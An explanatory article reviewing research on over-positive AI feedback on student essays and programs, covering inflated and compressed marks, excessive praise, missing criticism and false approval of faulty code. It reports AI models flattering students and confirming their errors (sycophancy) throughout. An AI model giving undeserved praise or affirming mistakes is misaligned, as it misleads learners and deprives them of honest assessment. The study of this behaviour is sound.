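# Over-positive AI feedback on student work, and what research shows about praise and criticism

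## What feedback on student work is for, and what makes it too positive

Feedback on student work is information about something a student has made, such as a mark on an essay, a comment in the margin, or a note that a program crashes on empty input. Teachers and classmates used to supply nearly all of it. Many students now also get comments within seconds by pasting their drafts into a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text). Feedback is over-positive when it is more favourable than the work warrants, through an inflated mark, excessive praise or missing criticism.

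An invented example will help. Suppose a fourteen-year-old hands in this paragraph on whether schools should require uniforms:

> School uniforms make students get better grades. At Northfield School grades went up the year after uniforms came in, which proves that uniforms help people concentrate. Also uniforms look smart. That is why every school should have them.

The main fault is in the reasoning. Grades at one school rose after a change, and the student takes the change to be the cause, though a new head teacher or an easier exam would fit the same facts. Say that a fair mark is 4 out of 10. A flattering reply might run:

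> What a compelling paragraph! You are clearly a gifted writer, and your use of real evidence makes your case hard to resist. A little more detail would make it perfect. 9/10.

And a corrective but kind one:

> You found a real case instead of just giving your opinion, and that's a good habit. But the Northfield example doesn't justify the word "proves" yet. What else changed there that year? You could check whether grades also rose at a nearby school without uniforms. If they did, you'd need to rethink the claim. The line about looking smart has nothing to do with grades, so I'd cut it or give it its own paragraph. I'd give this a 4/10 for now.

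Both replies are warm. Only from the corrective one could the student learn that the argument has a hole in it.

According to the most cited account, *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), the main purpose of feedback is to reduce the gap between a student's present understanding or performance and a goal. To do so, it has to answer three questions: "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?" The flattering reply gets "How am I going?" wrong, and its advice to add detail leads the student away from the fault. The corrective reply gives the student a next step, finding a comparison school, and its objection to "proves" also makes the goal a little clearer. Students can also close the gap by lowering the goal, as Hattie and Timperley point out, and a mark of 9 out of 10 makes that very easy.

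Psychologists use the term feedback intervention for any deliberate act of giving someone information about how they performed a task. It is a wide term, and a bare score counts as much as a page of comments. Corrective feedback is narrower: it names a fault and gives a way to repair it, in whatever tone. (Hattie and Timperley use the phrase more loosely, for information on whether a task went right or wrong.)

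The words "in whatever tone" are needed because people easily mistake harshness for rigour. Consider a third reply to the uniforms paragraph:

> Careless. There is a comma missing after "Also", and the last sentence is weak. 4/10.

The mark is fair and the comment isn't flattering, but like the gushing reply, it doesn't point out the fault in the argument.

Feedback that is warm and also corrects mistakes is fairly common. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied comments that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students in Munich. One question asked students to select all the measures of central tendency from a list. One student chose the mean and the median but left out the mode, and GPT-4's reply pointed out the omission, explained it, and included the words "Good work". The researchers treat this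 as flattery that could distract from the advice. That may be so, but the student had two of the three measures right and found out which one was missing. The tone is also unsurprising, because the platform's standing instructions told the model to use positive, motivating language throughout.

Praise can be informative when it is specific. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes *Writor*, a writing tool that praises particular achievements, such as a last sentence that sums up its paragraph well, and offers slightly more suggestions than compliments. Unlike "Great job," this kind of praise shows a student what to keep in the next draft.

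### Inflated marks, excessive praise and missing criticism

Each form of over-positive feedback can occur without the others. If the corrective reply above gave an 8 instead of a 4, the mark would be inflated, but the comment would be just as sound. If the reply kept the 4 and all the advice about Northfield but added "You are one of the finest young writers I have ever read," the excessive praise would be the only problem. If the whole reply were "4/10. Add more detail," the mark and wording would not be generous, but the criticism that the paragraph needed would be missing. This last form is the easiest to overlook because nothing on the page looks like flattery. A reader has to go back to the student's work to see what the comment left out.

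These forms of over-positive feedback can also occur separately in real data. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared instructors' marks and comments on 3,041 short answers from computer science courses at a Spanish university with those of three language models. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek marked more strictly than the instructors, by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale, yet it included praise in 83.5% of its comments, against the instructors' 63.7%. It pointed out missing content more often than the instructors did, but flagged a misconception in only 7.4% of its comments, against their 15.0%. Another of the models, Qwen, marked more leniently than the instructors, by 1.28 points.

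Those figures may overstate praise, because the researchers counted it by searching for phrases such as "you cover" and "correctly", which also catch plain acknowledgement. A high count also does not show that the praise was undeserved. The figures for the worst answers are stronger evidence of excessive praise. On answers that instructors had given 0 to 2 points, 22.6% of the instructors' comments included praise, compared with 47% to 57% of the three models' comments.

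*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) names two forms of over-positive feedback, "positive feedback bias" (too much praise) and "feedback withholding" (too little criticism). In that study, language models commented on the same essays under different descriptions of the student. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. The quality of the essays cannot explain the difference, since the essays were the same.

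### How much praise is warranted, and praise of what

Praise is excessive when it exceeds the warranted amount, which depends on the quality of the work and what could be expected of that student. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, illustrate this with simple arithmetic. A five-year-old who gets a sum right may deserve an enthusiastic reply, but the same enthusiasm would look silly if the person were an engineer. Their formula for excess praise subtracts the warranted praise from the praise observed. In the uniforms example, "that's a good habit" is about right for a fourteen-year-old who went looking for evidence, but it would be patronising to a doctoral student in statistics.

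Praise can also be about the student (person praise), how the student worked (process praise) or what the student produced (outcome praise). The flattering reply contains person praise ("You are clearly a gifted writer") and outcome praise ("What a compelling paragraph!"), while the corrective reply contains process praise ("You went and found a real case"). Corpus and Lepper (2007) give an example of each: "You're a wonderful artist" (person), "What a careful job you did" (process) and "What a wonderful oil painting" (outcome, which they call "product").

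Psychologists care about what is being praised because praise suggests why the student succeeded. Corpus and Good (2020) reason in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* that a child who hears that success means being smart may conclude that failure means being dumb. Small differences in wording matter, since "You are good at math" describes a lasting trait, while "You did a good job in math" describes one occasion.

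Any of the three kinds of praise can be excessive. A teacher who admires the tremendous effort behind a paragraph the student wrote in five minutes, for example, has inflated process praise. Studies also categorize praise differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Hattie and Timperley sort feedback by whether it concerns the task, the process, the student's self-regulation (how students monitor and direct their own work) or the self. They give "Great effort" as an example of feedback about the self, but under the threefold division it would be process praise.

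Excessive praise from a language model is one kind of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish these behaviours. A reply can contradict a student and still praise too much, and "I understand why you feel that way" validates a feeling without judging anybody's work. Feedback can also be over-positive without being sycophantic. A model that fails to detect the flaw in the Northfield argument will leave out the criticism, making its comment over-positive, but the cause is a lack of skill rather than a tendency to please the student. A reader usually cannot identify the cause from the comment alone.

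### Ratings, revisions and learning

Whether feedback is too positive is a separate question from how it affects students, which researchers measure in three ways. A learner rating is the student's own judgement of the feedback, such as a like, a star score or a choice between two replies. A revision gain is the improvement from the draft before feedback to the draft after it. A learning outcome is what the student can later do without help, measured with a test or a new task. Suppose the fourteen-year-old gives the corrective reply four stars, then improves the paragraph by adding a comparison school. The feedback has earned a good rating and produced a revision gain. If the student writes an essay on banning phones a month later and notices, unprompted, that one school's results after a ban prove very little, that would show a learning outcome.

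Researchers usually report such differences as an effect size, and the commonest is d: the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Say that students who got corrective comments average 70 on a later test, students who got flattering comments average 65, and the standard deviation is 10. Then

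d = (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the corrective group does better than about 69% of the flattered group. With a standard deviation of 20, the same five points would give a d of 0.25. A negative d would mean that the corrective group did worse. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare a result in essay marks with one in exam points.

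*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 economics students at the University of Michigan. Teaching assistants commented on the students' drafts either unaided or with AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or ignore, so students saw only feedback that a person had approved. Essay scores rose by 23 percentage points between drafts with the AI help and by 17 without it, with a standard deviation of 16 in each group. Dividing the 6-point difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size (d) of about 0.38. The paper reports 0.50, alongside a statistical model that adjusts for the quality of the first draft and for differences between students and between assistants. Neither figure is a mistake, but effect sizes from different studies can differ partly because of how they were calculated.

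On a test after the revision, the two groups averaged 59% and 56%. The researchers found no significant difference, so the revision gain did not lead to a measurable gain in learning. But their analysis of the test scores controlled for the quality of the final draft, which would remove any learning that came from writing a better one. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a learning benefit than it first appears.

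Students can also prefer one kind of feedback without learning more from it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, gave 197 college students either fixed comments written by educators or AI comments that responded to each answer. Satisfaction averaged 4.46 out of 5 for the AI comments and 4.19 for the educators' (d just under 0.3), but scores on the test that followed did not differ significantly. The AI version also came with a relevant lecture slide and optional audio, so the higher rating may have had nothing to do with flattery. In the Munich study, 93% of the students surveyed found the comments useful, but that doesn't show what they learned. Well before chatbots, Hattie and Timperley warned that people like to get feedback even when it does nothing for their performance.

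Averages can also hide moderators, which are features of a study or a learner that make an effect larger, smaller or reversed. A student's confidence seems to be one. According to research that Hattie and Timperley review, correction has its greatest effect on students who were sure of a wrong answer, while students who were unsure of theirs largely ignore it. The student who wrote "proves" in the uniforms paragraph may be the sort whom a correction would help most.

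### How a chat model is trained

A chat model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, whether a student's essay or a teacher's comment on it. But it is not yet much use as a tutor, because given only the uniforms paragraph, it might produce another paragraph about uniforms. Developers therefore train it further to predict the next token in example conversations that contain good replies.

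Preference training comes after that. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one; a rater might see a flattering and a corrective reply to the uniforms paragraph side by side. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a model trained to predict ratings or preferences. They adjust it until the replies raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chat model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers change the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected replies, some use another AI model as the rater, and many add training on problems whose answers a program can check. When a student clicks a thumbs-up under a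 comment, the company that runs the tutor can store the click and use it as another preference.

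## AI marks and comments on essays compared with those of teachers

Researchers nearly always judge whether an AI comment is kinder than an essay deserves by comparing it with a human marker's verdict. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, used human verdicts as the standard for more than 5,000 essays. Two of their three sets come from ASAP, a public collection of essays by school students in grades 7 to 10. One has 1,783 essays, each marked from 1 to 6 by two people, and the other has 1,569 essays, marked from 0 to 12. The third set, DREsS, has 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, marked by specialists in English teaching.

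Six models marked the essays: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 from Meta. Each model received the essay question, the rubric (the criteria and what each level of mark requires), the range of possible marks and the essay itself, and had to return a mark and a short explanation. The researchers gave the models no extra training because they believe most teachers will use them without it.

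One of their measures of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It takes the gap between two markers on each essay, squares it, averages the squares, and compares the result with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Because the differences are squared, one essay on which the markers differ by four marks counts as much as sixteen essays on which they differ by one.

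On both ASAP sets, the two human raters' marks agreed with a kappa of 0.72. No model got above 0.30 with either rater, and the best result on DREsS, from Llama 4, was 0.34. Some models ranked the essays better than these figures suggest. On the first ASAP set, Llama 3's marks had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater's but a kappa of 0.30, so it ranked the essays fairly well even though its marks were far from the rater's. Marks that are too high overall or too bunched together lower kappa but not correlation.

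Models that disagree with human markers do not always give higher marks. On the ASAP set with the 0 to 12 scale, most of the models' marks were lower than the human ones, and GPT-3.5's were especially low. On DREsS, Llama 2 gave higher marks than the human markers at most levels of quality. Across the sets, the models tended to mark weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. On the 1 to 6 scale, however, several models agreed fairly well with the raters about the very worst essays, though GPT-5 mini marked them too high.

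Mathew and colleagues then read the essays with the biggest gaps between human and AI marks. The essays that the models overrated were often readable but short, with little support for their claims, and the models often commented that the student had addressed the question. The uniforms paragraph is similar, with four clear sentences on the topic but a gap in the argument. Every essay with the maximum human mark contained at least one error that a grammar checker could find, most often a spelling mistake. People overlooked these errors, while the models often pointed them out and gave a lower mark. The researchers suggest that people forgive small errors when the argument is well developed, but say that the existing datasets cannot test this.

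### Compression towards the middle

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tended to give essays higher marks than human markers did. Times Higher Education covered the study in *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). The researchers had two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant) mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university. The models scored each essay on seven criteria, each out of 100, and the researchers combined the scores using the course's weights.

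The academics' overall marks averaged 66.1, and in most conditions the models' averages were a few marks higher. But ChatGPT tended to raise the marks of essays the academics had scored low and reduce those of essays they had scored high. According to the researchers' statistical model, it would give roughly 66 to an essay that an academic had marked at 50, and roughly 67 to one marked at 80.

(The news story also mentions a gap of 40 marks on one essay. In the paper, that gap is on a single criterion, organisation. The largest differences in overall marks were 21 above the academic's and 24 below.)

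This is compression: the models use a narrower band of marks than people do, so both ends move towards the middle. A little algebra shows why it favours the weakest students. Let h be the human mark for an essay and H the average human mark. Let g be the model's general generosity, meaning how far its average is above H. Let b be the number of marks by which the model's mark rises, on average, when the human mark rises by one. Then

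expected excess = g + (1 − b)(H − h).

If b is 1, every essay gets the same bonus, g. If b is below 1, the excess grows the further an essay falls below the average. For example, if the teacher's and the model's averages are both 6 out of 10 (so g is 0) and b is 0.5, the uniforms paragraph, worth 4, gets 5. An essay worth 2 gets 4, and one worth 9 gets 7.5. If the model also adds one mark to every essay, the essay worth 2 gets 5, three marks too many, and the one worth 9 gets 8.5, only half a mark too few. In the bioscience study, b was 0.038.

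The ends of the scale add to the effect. If 1 is the lowest mark, any error in marking an essay that deserves a 1 must make the mark too high.

Some of this pattern would also appear if a second teacher marked the essays. Marking is noisy, and an essay with a very low mark has often had a harsh marker as well as real faults, so a second marker will on average put it nearer the middle. The two ASAP raters' marks have a correlation of 0.72, so an essay that one rater puts two marks below the average will typically be about 1.4 below it with the other, which makes b about 0.7. Only one academic marked each bioscience essay, so noise probably explains part of the 16-mark excess. It can't easily explain a b close to zero, unless the academics' marks were almost unrelated to quality.

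The Cambridge-led project OpRaise has better human marks for comparison, because the universities had moderated them (checked them for consistency) as part of their normal examining. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) covers 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the essays. These models were much stronger than most of those in the other studies, but on average all three still gave several marks too many to essays that examiners had marked at 50, and several too few to essays marked at 75. The models and the examiners agreed best in the upper 50s and low 60s.

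OpRaise also compared the spread of each model's marks with that of the examiners' marks, with a score of 1 meaning they were equal. The scores ran from 0.47 (Gemini on the Cambridge essays) to 0.82 (Claude on the Nottingham ones). Noise widens the examiners' spread a little, so even a perfectly accurate marker might score somewhat below 1, and 0.82 may be close to harmless. A score of 0.47 means that Gemini's marks had less than half the examiners' spread.

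The three models' combined marks matched the examiners' degree class for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* gives the researchers' likely explanation, that human marks varied least at Cambridge and most at Manchester. Compression would produce this pattern, because a marker who gives mostly middling marks will match the examiners most often when their marks are also close to the middle.

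Mathew and colleagues found that models overrate short essays, while OpRaise found that models give higher marks to longer ones. Both findings can be true. In the school essays, human marks rose steeply with length, so a model that gave less weight to length would mark the short ones too generously. In the psychology essays, the examiners' marks had almost no relation to length, so even a slight tendency to mark longer essays higher would be noticeable.

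Marks can be compressed, with weak essays marked too high and the best too low, even if the marker has no tendency to please. A marker who can't tell good essays from bad ones, or who avoids extreme marks to be safe, will produce the same pattern, and a flatterer would have little reason to mark the best essays down. But a weak student who asks a chatbot for a mark is still likely to get one that is too high. In the UK, 50 is a lower second-class mark and 66 is an upper second, so a student given 66 for an essay worth 50 may reasonably conclude that little needs fixing.

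### Does the praise follow the mark?

Mathew and colleagues tested whether the models' comments matched their marks, since an inflated mark could still come with a frank comment. They used a separate language model to find sentences in the comments about particular qualities, such as organisation or grammar, and classify them as praise or criticism. On DREsS, criticism was common in comments on essays the models marked low and almost absent for those they marked highest, where praise often appeared for more than 80% of essays. On the first ASAP set, the link between marks and comments was clear for content, organisation and awareness of the audience, but inconsistent for word choice, sentence fluency and mechanics.

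The researchers rightly take this as a sign that the models mark coherently. But they sorted the comments by the models' own marks, so the result can't show that the praise was deserved. If a weak essay gets too high a mark and the comment matches it, the comment is probably too kind as well. The match also makes the error harder for the student to notice, because nothing in the comment casts doubt on the mark.

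What the models praise also matters. On DREsS, they most often praised content, while their criticism tended to be about language. That emphasis is reasonable for people learning English, but it would be a poor fit for the uniforms paragraph, because the student would be told that the evidence was good and the commas needed work.

### Fifteen trainee teachers and the "praise paradox"

Thomson, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond artificial encouragement*, showed students feedback from both AI and teachers on the same work. Fifteen first-year trainee teachers in Australia wrote essays of about 1,400 words on comparative education. Experienced teacher educators and ChatGPT-4 both marked the essays, and ChatGPT-4 also wrote about 200 words of feedback on each one.

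ChatGPT consistently gave higher grades than the human markers. One student, whom the paper calls Amber, got a fail from the human markers and a credit, two grades higher, from ChatGPT. The human markers gave Grace and Lyn passes, while ChatGPT gave Grace a distinction and Lyn a high distinction, the top grade. ChatGPT wrote that Amber's essay showed "a solid understanding" of the subject, while the human marker wrote that she had "some understanding" and objected to a picture that her text did not explain.

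Nine of the fifteen students answered a survey afterwards. Eight agreed that the AI feedback was supportive, but only two found it valuable overall. Three found it actionable, while all nine found the human feedback actionable. Thomson and colleagues call this the "praise paradox", in which feedback is so uniformly positive that students stop valuing it.

The prompt, however, asked for strengths-based, supportive comments, so the study can't show how ChatGPT comments on essays by default. Its authors acknowledge that their instructions probably contributed to the high grades and may have made the tone more uniformly positive. But the instructions also asked for areas for improvement, so they don't fully explain feedback that left students with nothing to work on.

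It is also unclear whether the students disliked the praise. One wrote, "It was nice, but I didn't know what to fix," which is a complaint about missing criticism. The same students might have liked warm feedback that also explained how to fix the essay. Judging by their answers, they knew which feedback came from the AI (one remarked that AI hasn't worked with children), and they had just seen two conflicting grades for their own essay. One student preferred the AI feedback because it had given a pass, and admitted that this wasn't fair. Nine replies are too few to establish what students in general prefer, and there are much larger surveys on that question.

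### Counting praise

Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, tested something closer to the models' default behaviour. At the University of Trento, 142 trainee teachers in 35 groups redesigned a lesson that had gone badly. Seven models then gave feedback on each group's design. The prompt described "an experienced and impartial university lecturer" and asked for constructive suggestions, but not for praise or encouragement.

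Each of the seven models praised all 35 designs. Depending on the model, between 0% and 14% of the feedback included correction of errors, which in this scheme mostly means slips of form, such as spelling. The models often criticised larger matters. Every model questioned the structure or approach of at least 74% of the designs and gave specific advice on at least 86%. Criticism of content varied much more: it appeared in 86% of the feedback from three of the models, but in only 23% from GPT-4o and 14% from Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

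The study recorded only whether praise was present, so one kind word in a page of objections would count the same as a page of compliments. GPT-4o did the counting and was also one of the seven models being assessed, all of which date from 2024. A design that a group has worked on for two and a half hours will also usually deserve some praise.

Praise can appear in most comments yet make up very little of their text, so the choice of measure affects how much praise there seems to be. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found personal remarks such as "Well done!" in 68% of the 276 comments they analysed closely, but those remarks made up only 3% of the text. Students with full marks received them far more often than students with zero marks. These were short exam answers, not essays, and the model had instructions to be positive.

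Human markers are not a neutral baseline either. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 study in which 16 experienced evaluators and GPT-3.5 commented on 200 history essays by students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers told the human evaluators to "glow and grow", which meant praising something first and then naming something to improve, and told the model to be friendly and encouraging. If the human evaluators followed their instructions, a count like the one from Trento would show praise in all of their comments too.

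The researchers rated the quality of the feedback on a five-point scale, and the humans averaged 4.0 to the model's 3.6. The model was slightly better at addressing reasoning and the use of evidence, the features that mattered most for the assignment. The humans gave clearly better feedback to the strongest and weakest writers. On one essay, a human evaluator told the student that a historical fact was wrong, while the model appeared to confirm the student's version. Confirming an error is the most harmful kind of over-positive feedback, and it can happen without a warmer tone. The raters were not supposed to know who had written which comments, but they could often recognize the model's by their style.

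These studies do not show that AI feedback on essays always contains more praise than a teacher's. Models can also mark more strictly than teachers, as GPT-3.5 did on the school essays. A model can both mark strictly and praise often, as DeepSeek's did in the Spanish computer science courses.

### What the prompt, the model and the rubric each contribute

Kay and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by having ChatGPT mark the same essays under four conditions. The table shows how far ChatGPT's average overall mark was above or below the academics' average of 66.1.

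| What ChatGPT had to work with | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric and one essay | +1.2 (not significant) | −3.6 |
| The rubric, with the essays one after another in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| The rubric and some human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| The rubric and some human marks with comments | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

Just putting the essays in one long chat raised GPT-5.1's average by almost 11 marks. The researchers suspect that the model's marking drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not test this. A student who pastes draft after draft into the same chat might also see marks rise for reasons unrelated to the writing.

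Changing the prompt did much less to reduce compression. In all four conditions, the AI marks were still less spread out than the academics'. OpRaise tried 27 prompts for each model, combining three levels of rubric detail, three ways of calibrating the marks and three ways of reasoning towards a mark. Some of the prompts told the model what distribution of marks to expect, and some also told it to correct for its bias. Even in the best-performing versions, the marks still clustered towards the middle. Mathew and colleagues tried adding the student's grade level, or two essays with their human marks. This modestly improved agreement with people in some cases, but hardly changed how a model ranked the essays.

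The prompt's effect on tone is harder to determine. Agostini and Picasso found praise everywhere without asking for it, so encouraging instructions can't be the only source. But neither they nor Thomson and colleagues gave the same model the same essays with both a neutral and an encouraging prompt, so it is unclear how much of Amber's credit came from ChatGPT and how much from its instructions. *Marked Pedagogies* found that describing the student differently can also change the praise.

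AI models differ in how generously they mark essays and in which qualities raise the mark. *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, describes a comparison of AI models with 37 teachers who rated 20 German school essays on ten criteria. Overall, the models were more generous than the teachers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to give an essay similar scores on every criterion, so a polished style could raise the score for a weak plot. OpenAI's o1 was closer to the teachers in how it distinguished between criteria. Two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, sometimes gave almost identical scores to different essays.

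Newer models do not always match human marks more closely than older ones. In Mathew and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini came closer to the human marks than GPT-4.1 did on the ASAP essays, but GPT-4.1 was closer on DREsS. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In the OpRaise data, agreement between each pair of models had a kappa above 0.74, while the three models combined reached only 0.33 to 0.61 with the examiners. A student who doubts one chatbot's mark and asks another will therefore often get a similar mark, which is very weak evidence that the first was right.

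The evidence on rubrics is the most limited. Kay and colleagues point out that many rubrics separate the top marks with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers have a sense of what these words mean that a model may lack, so the researchers propose concrete descriptions for each band of marks instead. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the full rubric with detailed descriptions was among the options that OpRaise tried. Rubrics may influence comments more than marks. The models differed most in what they praised and criticised in the first ASAP set, whose rubric did not list the separate qualities that Mathew and colleagues were tracking. A teacher who wants a model to look for unsupported claims would do well to name them in the rubric.

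## AI feedback on programming assignments, where tests can check the praise

When a student submits a program, a computer can run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A set of such checks is called a test suite, and its verdict doesn't depend on how generous a marker feels. Essays have nothing like it. In an invented example, a student has to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty:

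```
def f(x):
    t = 0
    for i in range(len(x)):
        t = t + x[i]
    return t / len(x)
```

Suppose a chatbot says of a student's function, "Excellent! This handles every case, and the code is beautifully clear." The function passes a test with the numbers 2, 4 and 6, but with an empty list it divides by zero and crashes, so the student learns within a second that it doesn't handle every case. These tests don't check whether the code is clear, and the names f, x and t are meaningless to a reader. If the student fixes the crash, every test will pass, but the code will be no clearer. The tests would also pass if the student had copied the function from a friend without understanding it.

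Praise for readability, design, understanding or anything else the tests don't cover can still be inflated. Tests can also be wrong. Jacobs and Jaschke (2024), in *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*, describe Tutor Kai, a GPT-4 tutor that 51 students tried in an introductory course at the University of Siegen. One task's tests required an amount of money to be accurate to the twelfth decimal place. Some correct solutions failed because of rounding, and GPT-4, which had the test results in its prompt, described errors that did not exist.

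### False approval and false alarms

A model that reads a program without running it can approve code that fails or reject code that works. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez, 2025) measured both errors on 514 exam answers to five Python problems at the University of Barcelona. The prompt listed the tests, but the models could not run them. GPT-4 Turbo called about 9% of the failing programs correct and about 37% of the working ones incorrect. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were about 26% and 46%.

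GPT-4 Turbo did worse than its average on a problem that required students to count the ones in a sorted list efficiently, approving 30% of the failing answers. Depending on the problem, 4% to 33% of its comments on failing programs identified none of the faults that made the tests fail, while about half raised issues unrelated to the tests. A student could therefore receive plenty of criticism and still not know why the program didn't work.

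Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a similar imbalance in more than 700 standard programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it accepted 2% to 11% of the buggy programs, depending on the set of tasks, and rejected 26% to 36% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted at most 5% of the buggy programs but rejected 45% to 74% of the correct ones. Other models were more lenient, with Mistral Small accepting 40% of the buggy programs in one set. But none of the code came from students, and the prompt told the model to review it as a senior engineer, so the results don't show how a model responds when it knows that a beginner will read its verdict.

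AI marks for student code can also be lower than human marks. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) compared AI and human marks for 79 submissions in a pilot at UNSW Canberra. The AI marks averaged 60 and the human marks 81. However, the two sets of marks were not significantly correlated, so the weakest programs may still have received higher marks than they deserved, as weak essays do when marks are compressed.

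Undeserved praise is harder to find in this research, partly because the prompts often ask for faults. Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, told GPT-4 Turbo to find "all kinds of errors" in 55 Java programs by students in Munich, and ran each program through it three times. They noted that the feedback contained no motivational statements, whereas the models in the Trento study had praised every lesson design without being asked. About 22% of the comments were inconsistent, and some called a submission correct before listing an error to fix, which a student in a hurry might miss.

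### Whether students can spot a wrong comment

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez also gave 11 first-year students four programs with GPT-4 Turbo's comments and asked whether the comments identified real errors. Students who said yes then rated the comments' usefulness from 1 to 5. The students returned 40 of the 44 questionnaires.

| Program and comment | Students who believed the comment | Their average usefulness rating |
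|---|---|---|
| Palindrome problem: faulty program, real error found | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
| Palindrome problem: faulty program, errors misidentified | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Text-compression problem: faulty program, some real errors found | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Text-compression problem: correct program, invented errors | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

On the text-compression problem, more students believed the false comment than the true one, and those who believed it gave it a higher rating. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings also leave out everyone who recognized that a comment was wrong. Still, six students accepted criticism of a working program that they could have run to check. Many of those who judged correctly had run the code, while some students found a wrong comment "perfect".

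These mistakes were false criticisms and wrong diagnoses, so the study provides little evidence about whether students would recognize false praise. False praise may be harder to catch, since a student told that a program is fine has less reason to test it again. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), by contrast, tested a debugging chatbot instructed to affirm users' mistaken beliefs.

Students' ratings in Tutor Kai were no better a guide to quality. Students had to rate each comment from 1 to 7 before continuing, and the average was 5.54. Four heavy users almost always clicked the top score just to continue, and without them the average fell to 5.05. Jacobs and Jaschke checked the comments on three tasks themselves. The task with the highest average rating, 6.3, was the one with the faulty tests. Only 51% of its comments named every real problem, compared with 87% on the task with the lowest rating,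 4.8.

### Ten thousand submissions at Berkeley

Researchers can also judge a comment by what the student does after reading it. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 submissions from CS61A, an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, to compare two tutors built on GPT-4. The baseline tutor, from autumn 2024, received the problem, the student's current and earlier code, and the test results. The misconception tutor, from autumn 2025, also had to pick out likely misunderstandings from the instructors' list and address them in its comment.

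GPT-4.1 then judged every comment on eight dimensions of teaching quality. The table gives the percentage of comments that met each standard.

| Dimension | Standard | Baseline tutor | Misconception tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Recognises a mistake | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Mistake location | Points to a real mistake and its place | 90.0 | 95.8 |
| Revealing the answer | Does not give the answer away | 94.0 | 99.7 |
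| Guidance | Offers correct, relevant help | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Actionability | Makes the next step clear | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Coherence | Fits what the student has done | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Tone | Encouraging or neutral, not offensive | 100 | 100 |
| Humanness | Sounds natural | 99.6 | 99.9 |

The tutors all scored the same on tone, because every comment was labeled encouraging or neutral and both labels were acceptable. A neutral note about a loop and a message calling the student a genius would both pass. None of the eight dimensions measures excessive praise. The tutors also had few chances to approve bad work, since they commented only when a submission had failed at least one test.

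To measure what students did with a comment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare each submission with the next one and judge the comment sentence by sentence. For a comment with M sentences, let rel be 1 for each sentence that influenced the student's edit and 0 for the rest. Let succ be 1 for each of those influential sentences that the student applied correctly. Then

RelScore = (rel₁ + … + rel_M) / M

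SuccScore = (succ₁ + … + succ_M) / (rel₁ + … + rel_M).

If a student acts on two of four sentences and gets one of the changes right, both scores are 0.5. A compliment such as "Nice start!" gives the student nothing to change, so it would normally lower RelScore, as would a useful explanation that led to no edit.

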